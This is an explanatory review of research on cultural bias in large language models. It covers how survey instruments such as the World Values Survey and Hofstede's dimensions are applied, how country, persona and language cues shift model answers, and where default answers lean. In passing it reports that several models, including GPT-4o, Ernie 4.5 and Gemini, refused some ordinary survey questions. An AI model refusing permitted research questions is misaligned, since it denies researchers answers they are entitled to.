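# Cultural bias and cultural alignment in large language models: how country, age and gender cues change their answers

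## How values are surveyed in people and put to a language model

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that learn from huge collections of text how to continue a piece of writing. They will answer questions about values, such as whom to trust, how much God matters or whether abortion can be justified. Researchers compare these answers with surveys of real people. They call a model culturally biased if, when no country is mentioned, its answers are closer to the surveyed values of some countries than of others. Cultural alignment is how close a model's answers are to those of one named population. Most of these studies use countries to represent cultures, which is a rough approximation.

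In *Calibrated to Whom*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) asked a model called JEV how important it would be to "have a job respected by your family and friends", with answers from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). One version of the request did not describe the respondent. In another, the respondent came from Saudi Arabia, and in others the respondent was also young or elderly. JEV, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, returns a probability for each of the five answers instead of writing text, so a researcher can see directly how a few added words change those probabilities.

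Those added words are cues. A cue is any information in a prompt (the text sent to a model) that states or implies a country, an age or a gender. A model's default answers are the ones it gives without any cue. To find out whether a cue brings a model's answers closer to those of real Saudis, or of elderly Saudis, researchers need to know how those people answer.

### The World Values Survey and its map

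The largest academic source is the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981 and runs in waves of about five years. The latest completed wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and has 294 questions, as Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) note in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. A sister project, the European Values Study, asks many of the same questions, and the Integrated Values Surveys merge the two. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used the merged data from 2005 to 2022, which contain 393,536 individual responses from 112 countries and territories.

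The simplest way to use such data is to take each question separately. If 62% of a country's respondents choose an answer, the target for a model is 62%. Statisticians first weight the respondents so that the sample resembles the population in age, sex and other characteristics.

Many studies instead place models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which plots each country as a single point. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy and tolerance). As a population becomes richer and better educated, later generations tend to hold more secular and self-expressive values. An age cue can therefore move a model along the same axes as a country cue.

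Ten items decide where a country goes. They cover happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, national pride, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is, and two short indices of post-materialism and autonomy. Tao and colleagues followed the official procedure:

1. Standardise each answer, so that a question with ten options does not outweigh one with three.
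2. Run a principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of the ten answers that capture the most variation between people. Keep two of these sums, rotated so that they are easier to interpret.
3. Rescale them. The survival/self-expression coordinate is 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38, and the traditional/secular coordinate is 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01, where PC1 and PC2 are the two sums.
4. Average the respondents of each country within a survey year, and then average the years.

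Tao and colleagues put the ten questions to the model itself, since it has no population to average. They standardised its answers using the means and spreads of the human answers, then applied the weights derived from the human data. This places the model on the same map as the countries, and its straight-line distance from a country's point measures the bias.

The map is convenient, but its two sums capture only 39% of the variation in the ten answers, so a model can match Finland's point with a mix of answers that is not very typical of Finland. The familiar coloured pictures, which people draw by hand, are even less precise. The Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* page describes them as approximate, and studies of models use the coordinates instead.

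### Hofstede's six dimensions

The other common measure comes from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch organisational anthropologist who compared IBM employees in different countries around 1970. His framework now describes national culture on six dimensions. The table defines each dimension and gives, as an example, the published scores that Asseri and Asseri used for Saudi Arabia and the United States.

| Dimension | A high score means that | Saudi Arabia | United States |
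|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | people with little power expect and accept inequality of power | 95 | 40 |
| Individualism | ties are loose, and people look after themselves and their immediate family | 25 | 91 |
| Masculinity | emotional gender roles are sharply distinct | 60 | 62 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | people feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations | 80 | 46 |
| Long-term orientation | society encourages thrift and effort in education for the future | 36 | 26 |
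| Indulgence | society leaves people free to enjoy life and have fun | 52 | 68 |

"Masculinity" here describes a society rather than a respondent's gender, although women on average score lower on it than men.

The current questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013 (VSM 2013), has 24 scored items, four for each dimension. The formula for individualism is

individualism = 35(m4 − m1) + 35(m9 − m6) + C

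where m4 is the mean answer to item 4, and so on. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), item 1 is time for personal or home life, item 4 is job security, item 6 is interesting work and item 9 is the respected job from the opening example. Low numbers mean "important". The score therefore rises when people care more about free time and interesting work, and falls when they care more about security and the respect of family and friends.

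C is a constant that the researcher chooses, for instance to bring scores into a range from 0 to 100. The choice affects how closely a model's scores appear to match a country's. Suppose a model answers 2 to everything except item 9, where it answers 3 as an American, 1 as a Saudi and 2 by default. The scores are then 35 + C, −35 + C and 0 + C. If C is 50, the American persona scores 85 and the Saudi persona 15, both near the published 91 and 25. If C is 0, they score 35 and −35, both far from the published scores. With the same answers, the default score matches Saudi Arabia exactly if C is 25 and the United States exactly if C is 91. The gap between the two personas does not depend on C. It is always 70 points, compared with 66 in the published scores.

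Bulté and Rigouts Terryn consider absolute scores impossible to compare because nobody has published the constants behind the country scores. Some studies compare them anyway. *CulFiT* (2025), which presents a method for training models on cultural material, measures the distance between a model's six scores and Hofstede's, and that distance depends on six constants. The 0–100 range is also a convention. According to the official *Dimension data matrix* page, Malaysia's power distance score was 104 until the site's owners reduced it to 100 in a version they prepared in 2014.

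Subtracting one group's score from another's removes the constant, but it doesn't make the groups comparable. In *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013), Hofstede insisted on matched samples, meaning people who are alike in every measurable respect except nationality. He criticised two researchers who surveyed 329 students at a university in the United Arab Emirates and were surprised that the scores differed from those of Arab IBM employees four decades earlier. Hofstede wrote that new samples usually reproduce the differences between countries but cannot be expected to reproduce the scores.

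Matching respondents across countries is easy with a model, and Asseri and Asseri wrote 12 Saudi and 12 American personas that differed only in the country. The human data are less well matched, because the two countries' published scores come from different respondents, periods and versions of the questionnaire. Eriksson and Gerlach (2021) found that country scores from three VSM 2013 scales correlated only weakly with earlier scores for the same dimensions. Komisarof and Akaliyski report in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* that the consultancy associated with Hofstede's framework updated the individualism scores in 2023.

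According to its official page, the *Values Survey Module* (VSM) is only for comparing societies, not other social categories such as age or gender. A researcher can still score an old and a young persona in the same way and measure the difference, so the VSM is useful for comparing the sizes of cue effects within one model. WVS answers are better for claims about how close a model's answers are to those of real people, because they need no constant and come from representative samples.

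### From questionnaire to prompt

Two stages of training shape a model's answers. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, from which it learns how people write about religion, work or marriage. In post-training, they adjust it with example answers and with ratings of its own answers, often from human raters. Either stage could tilt a model towards particular values, and the evidence doesn't yet separate their effects. Tao and colleagues suspected that human ratings had made one early ChatGPT model more secular, but could only speculate because OpenAI had disclosed little about its training.

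Researchers usually send the model a system prompt and a user prompt. The system prompt holds standing instructions that come before the conversation, which in an ordinary app are written by the company behind it. The user prompt holds the question. In most of their tests, Tao and colleagues put the description of the respondent in the system prompt and the survey question in the user prompt.

The same prompt can produce different answers on different calls. A text-writing model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely words are drawn, and at zero the output is nearly fixed. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn ran each prompt 12 times, varying only the temperature and a generic system prompt, and on average 87% of the replies agreed with the most common one. JEV has no temperature setting, yet its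 most probable answer stayed the same across 30 calls for only 83% to 89% of prompts, depending on how Asseri and Asseri laid out the request.

GPT-4's default answers about the importance of leisure time were sometimes "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", with the explanation that an artificial intelligence needs no leisure. Tao and colleagues avoided this by telling the model that it was "an average human being". Their default answers therefore come from a model playing a person with no specified country. Some VSM items suit a model even less. For example, the uncertainty avoidance score depends partly on how nervous respondents feel and on their health.

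A prompt can introduce a country in three main ways, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared them on the same WVS questions. A user cue, such as "I am from Egypt," says or implies who the user is without asking the model to play anyone. A persona prompt, such as "Answer as if you are from Egypt," asks the model to answer as the described person. A third-person prompt, such as "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?", asks for a prediction.

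These are different tasks. A prediction about Egyptians can be checked against a survey. When a prompt identifies the user as Egyptian, it isn't obvious that the answer should change at all, because an Egyptian who asks about the environment or the economy may not want the average Egyptian opinion back. The wordings did not fully separate these tasks, though, because every prompt, including the third-person one, ended by telling an unsure model to pick the option that "best matches your view".

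### Moving and moving closer

Two measurements describe what a cue does. The shift is the distance between a model's answers with the cue and its default answers, whatever the direction. The alignment gain is how much closer the cue brings the model to the target population, and it is negative if the model ends up further away:

alignment gain = (distance from default to population) − (distance from cued answer to population)

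Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time by default, and 60% of a country's people say yes. The default is 20 percentage points too high for that country. A country cue might then do any of the following.

| "Yes" with the cue | Shift | Distance from the country | Alignment gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 points | 10 points | +10 points |
| 40% | 40 points | 20 points | 0 |
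| 30% | 50 points | 30 points | −10 points |

In every row the model's answer moves down, which is the right direction. At 50% it has passed the country's figure but is still closer to it than before. At 40% it is as far below the country's figure as it was above it with no cue. At 30% it has moved the most and is further from the country's figure than with no cue. The gain can never be larger than the shift, so a model whose answer does not move cannot improve, but a large shift can leave the answer either closer to the country's figure or further from it.

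Questions with more than two options need a more general measure of the distance between two distributions of answers. For ordered answers, Wedgwood and colleagues measured how many answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For unordered answers, they measured the share that would have to change option. For a yes/no question, both measures equal the difference in percentage points.

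They also recorded only one answer per question and condition, so a model's "distribution" was either all yes or all no. If 60% of people in a country answer yes, a model that answers yes is still 40 points off. Some of the measured distance therefore comes from disagreement within a country, and no cue can remove it.

When the prompt included the user's country, the Chinese model Qwen3-235B's answers moved by an average of 0.169 on a scale from 0 to 1, but ended up 0.007 further from those of that country's people than its default answers had been.

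## What models answer when no country is named

Naming a country in the prompt can improve a model's answers only to the extent that its default answers differ from that country's. If a model already answers like the average Finn, naming Finland makes almost no difference, but naming Jordan may help a great deal. A little cultural bias in the default answers is unavoidable, because no single set of answers can be equally close to those of a hundred different countries. This does not explain why so many models are biased in the same direction, or why the bias is so large.

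### Five GPT models on the map

Most later work builds on a study by Tao and colleagues, although the models they tested are no longer current. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released between May 2020 and May 2024. The researchers put the ten map questions to each model in English, at temperature zero. Because small changes in wording can change an answer, they tried ten versions of the instruction, replacing "an average human being" with "a typical person", "an individual" or "a world citizen", and averaged the resulting positions. They tried only one version on GPT-3 because OpenAI withdrew it before they could try the others. They then measured each model's distance from 107 countries and territories, leaving out five more whose surveys lacked at least one of the ten questions.

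GPT-4o's default answers lay 0.20 map units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 3.95 from Ghana, 4.00 from Libya and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands and GPT-4 to Australia, and Jordan was furthest from all of them. All five models' answers leaned towards self-expression values but differed on the traditional/secular axis, with no trend over time.

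A model that took the instruction to answer as an average human being literally would match the average respondent in the pooled surveys. The map's rescaling formula puts that respondent at about 0.38 on the survival/self-expression axis and about zero on the other. All five models were further toward the self-expression end.

Tao and colleagues then named a country in the instruction, as in "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand", and did this for each of the 107 countries.

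| Model | Mean distance by default | Mean distance with the country named | Countries to which the model moved closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The study's best-known result, an improvement for 71–81% of countries, refers to the three later models. Because that percentage includes even the smallest improvements, GPT-3 scores high in the last column although its average distance hardly fell. The averages distinguish the generations more clearly, since naming the country reduced the distance by about a third for the three later models and by much less for the two earlier ones. The effect varied widely by country. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

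### Models made in China

Later models show the same lean that Tao and colleagues found. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the procedure with twelve models, and all ten that they could place on the map were in its self-expression half. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) instead gave the VSM 2013 to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. By default, most of them were closest to the United States among six countries, though the VSM's arbitrary constants make this weaker evidence than it looks.

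An obvious suspicion is that models lean towards the United States because Americans build them. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested it with ten American and ten Chinese models. The American group included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, and the Chinese group included DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Ernie 4.5. Every model answered two questionnaires, 20 times in each condition:

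- The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents say how well each describes them, from 1 to 5. The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants.
- A block of 19 WVS questions asks whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Here the comparison was with 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents.

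To compare a model with a person, the researchers standardised each one's ratings to an average of zero and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is then the same as their correlation. The similarity is 1 if the model's ratings rise and fall from item to item exactly as the person's do, and 0 if the two are unrelated. It therefore reflects priorities but not overall levels, so a model that rates every act somewhat more justifiable than the person does can still score 1.

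When the prompt named no nationality, all 20 models answered the moral questionnaire more like the Americans than like the Chinese participants. The same was true on the WVS for the models that answered every item. Five models, including GPT-4o and Ernie 4.5, always refused some WVS items and were left out of that comparison. Similarity to Americans exceeded similarity to Chinese respondents by 0.30 on the WVS items and by about 0.18 on the moral questionnaire. The researchers compared Chinese participants with the models' answers to the Chinese version, so English prompts don't explain these gaps. The WVS gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models, and a model's country of origin made no detectable difference on the moral questionnaire.

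The team also varied the survey language and added personas ("You are a Chinese national"). Similarity on the WVS items rose by 0.042 when the language matched the participant's country, and by 0.038 when the persona did. Switching from English to Chinese should therefore narrow the gap by about 0.08, since on average it brings the models 0.04 closer to Chinese people and takes them 0.04 further from Americans. Switching from an American to a Chinese persona should have about the same effect, so either change would leave most of the 0.30 gap.

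No single question accounts for the lean. When the researchers dropped the WVS item on homosexuality, which contributed most, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. The next largest contributions came from the items on corporal punishment, casual sex and wrongly claimed government benefits. Models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of the other two. On the moral questionnaire, about a third of the gap came from the statements about care. Models and Americans rated these above everything else, while Chinese participants gave them only average importance.

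The moral questionnaire is the less reliable of the two measures. Even the Chinese participants' average ratings were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so some of the models' apparent closeness to Americans would arise for almost any respondent. Haslett and colleagues found that the tilt toward Americans was substantially larger for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average. The WVS items don't have this problem, and they show the larger gap.

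### Whether the country of origin matters at all

Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *AI models as cultural beings*, published in *PNAS Nexus*. They gave established scales from cultural psychology to ChatGPT-3.5 and 4 and to ErnieBot-3.5 and 4, from the Chinese company Baidu. Each company's models largely reflected the norms, values and habits of thought of the culture their training data came from. In an experiment, people who worked with a model from their own culture came up with more useful solutions to local problems, but not more novel ones, and had no advantage on global problems. A field study using reports from supervisors and their subordinates found the same result.

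The two papers partly measure different things. Suppose that on some scale Americans average 20 and Chinese people 80, while ChatGPT scores 25 and ErnieBot 40. ErnieBot is then clearly more Chinese than ChatGPT, but still much closer to the American average than to the Chinese one. Comparing the models with each other would show distinct outlooks, while comparing them with both populations would show a shared American lean. The 0.03 difference that Haslett and colleagues found is of this kind.

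This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because "largely reflect" is a stronger claim than "slightly less American". The versions of Ernie and the questions also differed, and models that agree about divorce could still differ on a scale of thinking styles. But Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, tried many such measures on later models from the same two companies and got mixed results. They ran each combination of model and language 100 times. Of 18 measures on which psychologists have compared East Asians with Americans, the difference between the Chinese and American models matched the human pattern on seven, contradicted it on nine and was absent on two. In one task, models chose the two items that go best together from sets such as seagull, sky and dog. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, while Americans more often pair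 it with the dog. GPT-4o made the "East Asian" choice more often than Ernie 4.5 did.

Both studies compare only OpenAI's models with Baidu's, so neither can separate the effect of nationality from other differences between the two companies' models. The comparison of 20 models from many companies is better evidence about the effect of origin, which was small. Origin may matter more for political ideology. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, describes research which found that models tend to adopt the perspectives of the companies and countries that build them. A model could well follow its home government's position on a disputed politician and still answer questions about casual sex as an American would.

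### Where the lean comes from

Tao and colleagues suggested three possible causes of the lean: prompts in English, a skewed mix of training text, and the values of an American development team. The lean persists with Chinese prompts and in models built by Chinese developers, so neither English prompts nor American developers' values can fully explain it.

The training text is harder to rule out. About half of the text on the web is in English, according to estimates that Haslett and colleagues cite, and Chinese companies need as much text as anyone else. This makes the text a plausible cause, but outsiders can't test it on the leading models because the companies keep their training data secret. They can only test it on smaller models. *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024) reports one such experiment on mT5-small, a model far weaker than current ones, in which the researchers continued the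 training on religious texts in different languages. The values they measured in the model changed with the language, but the correlations with real survey answers stayed low throughout. Text in a language can therefore shift a model's values without bringing them close to those of the people who speak it.

*Value Drifts* (2025) tests post-training more directly by tracing a model's stances through its two main stages. The first stage, training on example answers, set the model's values. Those values mostly survived the second stage, in which the model learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. This is because both answers in widely used collections of such pairs express much the same values, so the model can learn little about values from the choice between them. When the researchers built pairs whose answers expressed very different values, the second stage did override the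 earlier ones. Human raters can therefore reshape a model's values, but public rating data mostly don't, though the leading companies' private data could have a different effect.

Two other findings also point to post-training, though neither is about how far a model's default answers are from a country's. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by David Rozado, in which conversational models leaned left on political tests while the same models before post-training were fairly neutral. The neutral scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that picks answers almost at random will also score near the centre.

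Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested Llama 3.1 70B at successive stages of Tulu 3, a published post-training recipe. The prompts described individual WVS respondents from twelve countries, so the answers were not defaults. Ziaei divided the spread of the model's answers within each country by the spread of the real answers. Before post-training, the ratio was 1.21 for Western, rich and democratic countries and 1.22 for the others, so the model's answers varied somewhat more than people's. Training on example answers made them much more uniform, especially for the countries furthest from the usual default. The ratio fell to 0.81 for the Western group and 0.43 for the rest, and later stages changed it little. In a smaller Qwen model, though, the two groups hardly differed at any stage, so post-training does not always produce this gap.

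On the WVS question of whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, GPT-4o gave the same answer for every respondent in every country, however they were described. Kenyans in the survey averaged 3.44 on the ten-point scale, where 1 means "never justifiable". Few developers would want to train a model out of that answer, though answers like it move a model away from some countries and towards others. Haslett and colleagues make a similar argument about care, the value on which the models and Americans differed most from Chinese participants. They argue that companies train their models to be harmless, and that harm is the opposite of care. Nobody has yet tested this by training otherwise identical models with and without the aim of harmlessness.

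If example answers set a model's values, Chinese models could also have acquired American values by training on the output of stronger American models. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with GPT models. The Decoder describes a study in which models from different companies often gave strikingly similar replies to open-ended requests, with long stretches word for word the same. The researchers suspected shared data, text written by other models or similar post-training, but had not tested any of these explanations. Copying would explain only how the lean spreads, not how the first model acquired it.

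The evidence so far suggests that post-training does much to determine which values a model expresses, and that the example answers matter more than the ratings. It doesn't explain why those values are closer to Finland's than to Jordan's. Researchers would need to take models whose training text is known and compare their default answers before and after each training stage with surveys from many countries.

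### Whether a default near the United States is American

Headlines about American values in Chinese models partly reflect which countries were compared. If a study compares models only with China and the United States, a model that answers like a Dutch person will count as American. On the full map of 107 countries, the United States was not among the three countries nearest to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo or GPT-4o. Their nearest neighbours were mostly Nordic countries, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand, so "Western" describes their default answers better than "American".

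The country closest to a model's answers can still be far from them. GPT-4's closest match, Australia, was 0.86 units away, four times as far as Finland was from GPT-4o. In the comparison of 20 models, the average similarity between a model and an individual person, over both nationalities and all prompts, was 0.43 on the WVS items and 0.21 on the moral questionnaire. People within each country disagree, so the average could not be near 1, but these scores are still lower than a typical American's would be. Models also reflect the views of some Americans less well than others. Ziaei cites earlier work in which models tuned on human ratings poorly reflected the views of people over 65.

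Saying that a model has a culture's values also suggests that its answers form a coherent pattern, as a person's do, but Hu and colleagues doubt this. They asked models to rate how often they would ideally like to feel various emotions, a question on which Americans tend to prefer excitement and East Asians calm. Ernie 4.5 rated both higher than GPT-4o did, and when the prompts were in English, it gave calm feelings the maximum rating of 5 in every run. The researchers interpret this as the cheerfulness of a trained assistant rather than a cultural preference. Tao and colleagues are also cautious, because people's answers to the WVS correlate with how they behave, and nobody can assume the same of a model.

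A close match between a model's default answers and a country's may mean little. GPT-4o's default answers were almost identical to Finland's, at a distance of 0.20, but when the prompt told the model it was a person born and living in Finland, the distance grew to 2.43.

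## What changes when a country is named or the language is switched

The prompt that moved GPT-4o's answers away from Finland's told it to answer as a Finn. Tao and colleagues used this kind of prompt for every country, so their finding that naming the country helped for 71–81% of countries applies only to prompts that assign a persona. Few people ask a chatbot to be a Finn, and they are more likely to write to it in Finnish, mention that they live in Helsinki, or ask what Finns think about something. The effects of these approaches differ a good deal, though researchers often treat them all as "cultural prompting".

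### The same questions with four different cues

Wedgwood and colleagues put 101 WVS questions to Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model's default was its answer to the question in English with no country mentioned. They then tried four cues. One changed only the language, for instance by asking the same question in Arabic. The other three kept the Arabic and added a user cue, a persona prompt or a third-person prompt that named Egypt.

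They did this for 13 language-country pairs. Arabic was paired with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, English with Great Britain, Kenya and the United States, and Spanish with Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. French was paired with Canada, Hindi with India, Russian with Russia, and Chinese with China. The target for each pair was the people who took the survey in that language in that country, so the "Canadian" answers come from people interviewed in French. For language alone, the target was everyone interviewed in that language.

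Each cell below gives the shift and then the alignment gain, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Language only | User cue | Persona prompt | Third-person prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 / −0.005 | 0.166 / 0.007 | 0.193 / 0.031 | 0.261 / 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 / −0.010 | 0.150 / 0.018 | 0.192 / 0.019 | 0.209 / 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 / 0.012 | 0.168 / 0.038 | 0.216 / 0.059 | 0.238 / 0.075 |
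| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 / −0.034 | 0.169 / −0.007 | 0.216 / 0.020 | 0.255 / 0.034 |

The shift grows from left to right in every model, but the kind of cue affects the gain much more than the shift. A third-person prompt moved GPT-5.4's answers about one and a half times as far as a user cue did, and the gain was ten times as large. Translating the question moved all four models' answers by more than 0.1, but it left three of the models slightly further from the people who speak the language.

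Even the best result is modest. The third-person prompt reduced GPT-5.4's distance from the survey answers by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. That fraction somewhat understates the prompt's effect, because part of the distance comes from disagreement among people within each country, which no cue can remove.

Part of the shift in the last three columns must come from translation. Wedgwood and colleagues named Egypt only in Arabic and China only in Chinese, so for most countries their figures combine the effects of the name and the language.

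Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that prediction works better than a persona because the third-person prompt changes the task. A persona prompt still asks for a first-person opinion, so the result is something like the model's own answer adjusted for the country. A prediction prompt asks about other people, and the model can answer from what it has read about them. This explanation fits the results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, where prediction beat persona in all 13 pairs, and for Qwen, where it did so in 11. It remains an interpretation, because the study did not look inside the models.

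Claude is the exception, because its shift rose from 0.150 with a user cue to 0.209 with a third-person prompt while its gain stayed at 0.018 or 0.019. Prediction beat persona in only 7 of the 13 pairs. Claude's default answers were slightly closer to the surveyed ones than GPT-5.4's, which left less to gain, but Qwen started from almost the same distance as Claude and gained nearly twice as much. The study does not explain the difference.

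Gemini has the highest gain in the table, but that figure is based on fewer answers. Gemini gave a usable answer to 79.0% of the third-person prompts, compared with 92.7% for Claude, 96.3% for Qwen and 96.7% for GPT-5.4. It refused most often in Arabic, and to a lesser extent in Russian and Hindi. Claude's few refusals were also concentrated in Arabic. The missing answers could bias Gemini's average gain in either direction. Gains are largest for Arabic-speaking countries, so missing answers there would lower the average, but it would be too high if Gemini refused the questions it would have got most wrong.

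### Which countries and topics improve

Jordan had the largest gain from third-person prompts in GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen. It had also been furthest from the older GPT models' default answers, so there was a large gap to close. Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also ranked high. At the low end, GPT-5.4 gained only 0.025 for the United States, 0.018 for Canada and 0.010 for Great Britain.

For all three of those countries, Qwen's predictions were further off than its default answers. About a quarter of its answers improved and about 40% got worse. The Finnish persona had the same problem. When a model's default answers are already close to a country's, naming the country should lead to only a few small corrections, but models tend to make large ones.

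Answers about religion improve most reliably. Third-person prompts improved GPT-5.4's answers by 0.187 on questions about religion and science, 0.111 on work and economic fairness, and 0.076 on morality. Claude also improved most clearly on religion and science. The questions that improved most include those on the importance of God, freedom versus security, and environmental protection versus economic growth. Answers about trust in institutions, fair elections and corruption improved little or got worse, and Qwen's answers got worse on average on both democracy and trust.

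GPT-5.4 predicted that Indians would have far more trust in institutions than they report, and it missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. It did better on religiosity, where it put the countries in broadly the right order. It had evidently picked up that Jordanians are more religious than Britons, which almost any text about the two countries would suggest, but people don't write in passing about how much Indians trust their courts or civil service.

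Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found much the same with older models. The models came closest to the real differences between countries on casual sex, sex before marriage and the importance of religion. On the importance of politics, and of knowing about science in daily life, they often got the direction of the differences wrong. The researchers point out that part of this is statistical, since large differences between countries are easier to reproduce than small ones.

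Models built for speakers of one language did not consistently do better than general models. Wedgwood and colleagues tested three: Jais for Arabic, Airavata for Hindi and a small YandexGPT for Russian. With third-person prompts, Jais moved 0.022 further from the Arabic-speaking countries, while the four general models moved between 0.036 and 0.121 closer. Airavata moved 0.031 closer to India, about the same as Claude and a third of GPT-5.4's 0.093. YandexGPT did slightly better than GPT-5.4 as a Russian persona (0.020 against 0.012) but far worse at predicting Russians (0.010 against 0.081). Jais and YandexGPT have only 8 billion parameters each (the numbers a model learns in training), while Qwen has 235 billion, so the comparison reflects size as much as where a model comes from.

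### Whether language alone changes the answers

The best-known evidence that switching the language changes a model's answers comes from Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They gave GPT a large set of measures from cultural psychology in Chinese and in English. Its answers in Chinese were more interdependent (focused on relationships and the group) and more holistic (focused on context), while its answers in English were more independent and analytic. Baidu's Ernie showed the same pattern.

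Sun and Wang (2025) dispute this in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*. They object that the original study used only two models and 4 to 12 items per task. They tried to repeat it with eight models and 30 to 60 items in each of four experiments, and none of the four showed an overall effect of language. Some models responded to language on particular tasks (GPT-4.1 on two, for example), but no model did so consistently.

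Sun and Wang's critique does not cleanly refute the original findings. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones, and they also required the models to justify each answer, which could change the answers. In one experiment they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, which would hide much of any effect of the language itself. *Nature Human Behaviour* declined to publish the critique, saying that it did not fundamentally challenge the original conclusions. Together, the two studies suggest that switching between Chinese and English can move some models in the expected direction on some tasks, and that the effect depends heavily on the items.

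Neither paper measures alignment. An answer can become "more Chinese" than the English one and still be far from what Chinese people say. The most thorough study of alignment is *LLMs and Cultural Values*, published in *Computational Linguistics* in July 2026, although its ten models are older. They include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn queried them between November 2024 and April 2025, using 63 questionnaire items (24 from the VSM and 39 from the WVS) in 11 languages, each paired with one country. Native speakers checked the translations. The researchers collected 332,640 answers in total.

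Their design separates the effect of the prompt's language from the effect of naming a nationality, which Wedgwood and colleagues had to combine. One prompt asked in the local language for the view of "a human", a second named a nationality in the local language, and a third named the nationality in English. They also tried the question without specifying whose view they wanted, but left it out of the comparisons because models sometimes answered it as an AI.

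They measured alignment with two kinds of correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. The first shows, for a single question, whether the model's answers rise and fall from country to country as people's do. It also works for VSM scores, because the arbitrary constants don't affect a correlation. The second shows, for a single country, whether the model's pattern of answers to 23 WVS questions resembles that country's.

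| Prompt | Differences between countries, VSM | Differences between countries, WVS | Match with the target country's pattern, WVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no nationality | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Local language, nationality named | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| English, nationality named | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Naming the nationality accounts for most of the improvement in how well the answers match a country's pattern. Adding the local language barely changes the match and makes the differences between countries less realistic. On the VSM items, switching language spread the models' answers across countries more widely than naming nationalities in English did, but that spread had little to do with how the countries really differ. When the prompt included both cues, the language probably masked some of the effect of naming the nationality.

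Haslett and colleagues' comparison of twenty American and Chinese models found language and persona about equally effective, each raising similarity by about 0.04. The choice of countries may explain the difference. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's data, China is one of the places where language helps. Prompts in Chinese brought the models' pattern closer to Chinese respondents, by 0.11, than prompts aimed at other countries did. Naming the nationality in Chinese increased this gain to 0.25, compared with 0.17 when it was named in English. Russian prompts moved the models away from Russ

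ians, by 0.10. Studies that use only Chinese and English, such as Lu and colleagues' and Sun and Wang's, could easily make switching languages look more effective than it is elsewhere.

### Why fluency does not bring opinions with it

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether a model that writes a language well also reflects its speakers' opinions, as it might after training on a lot of their text. They worked in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. In each language, they asked the model to imagine surveying several random people on a topic such as abortion, rather than give its own opinion, and did not say where those people lived. This let them compare the share of imagined respondents in favour with the share in real surveys.

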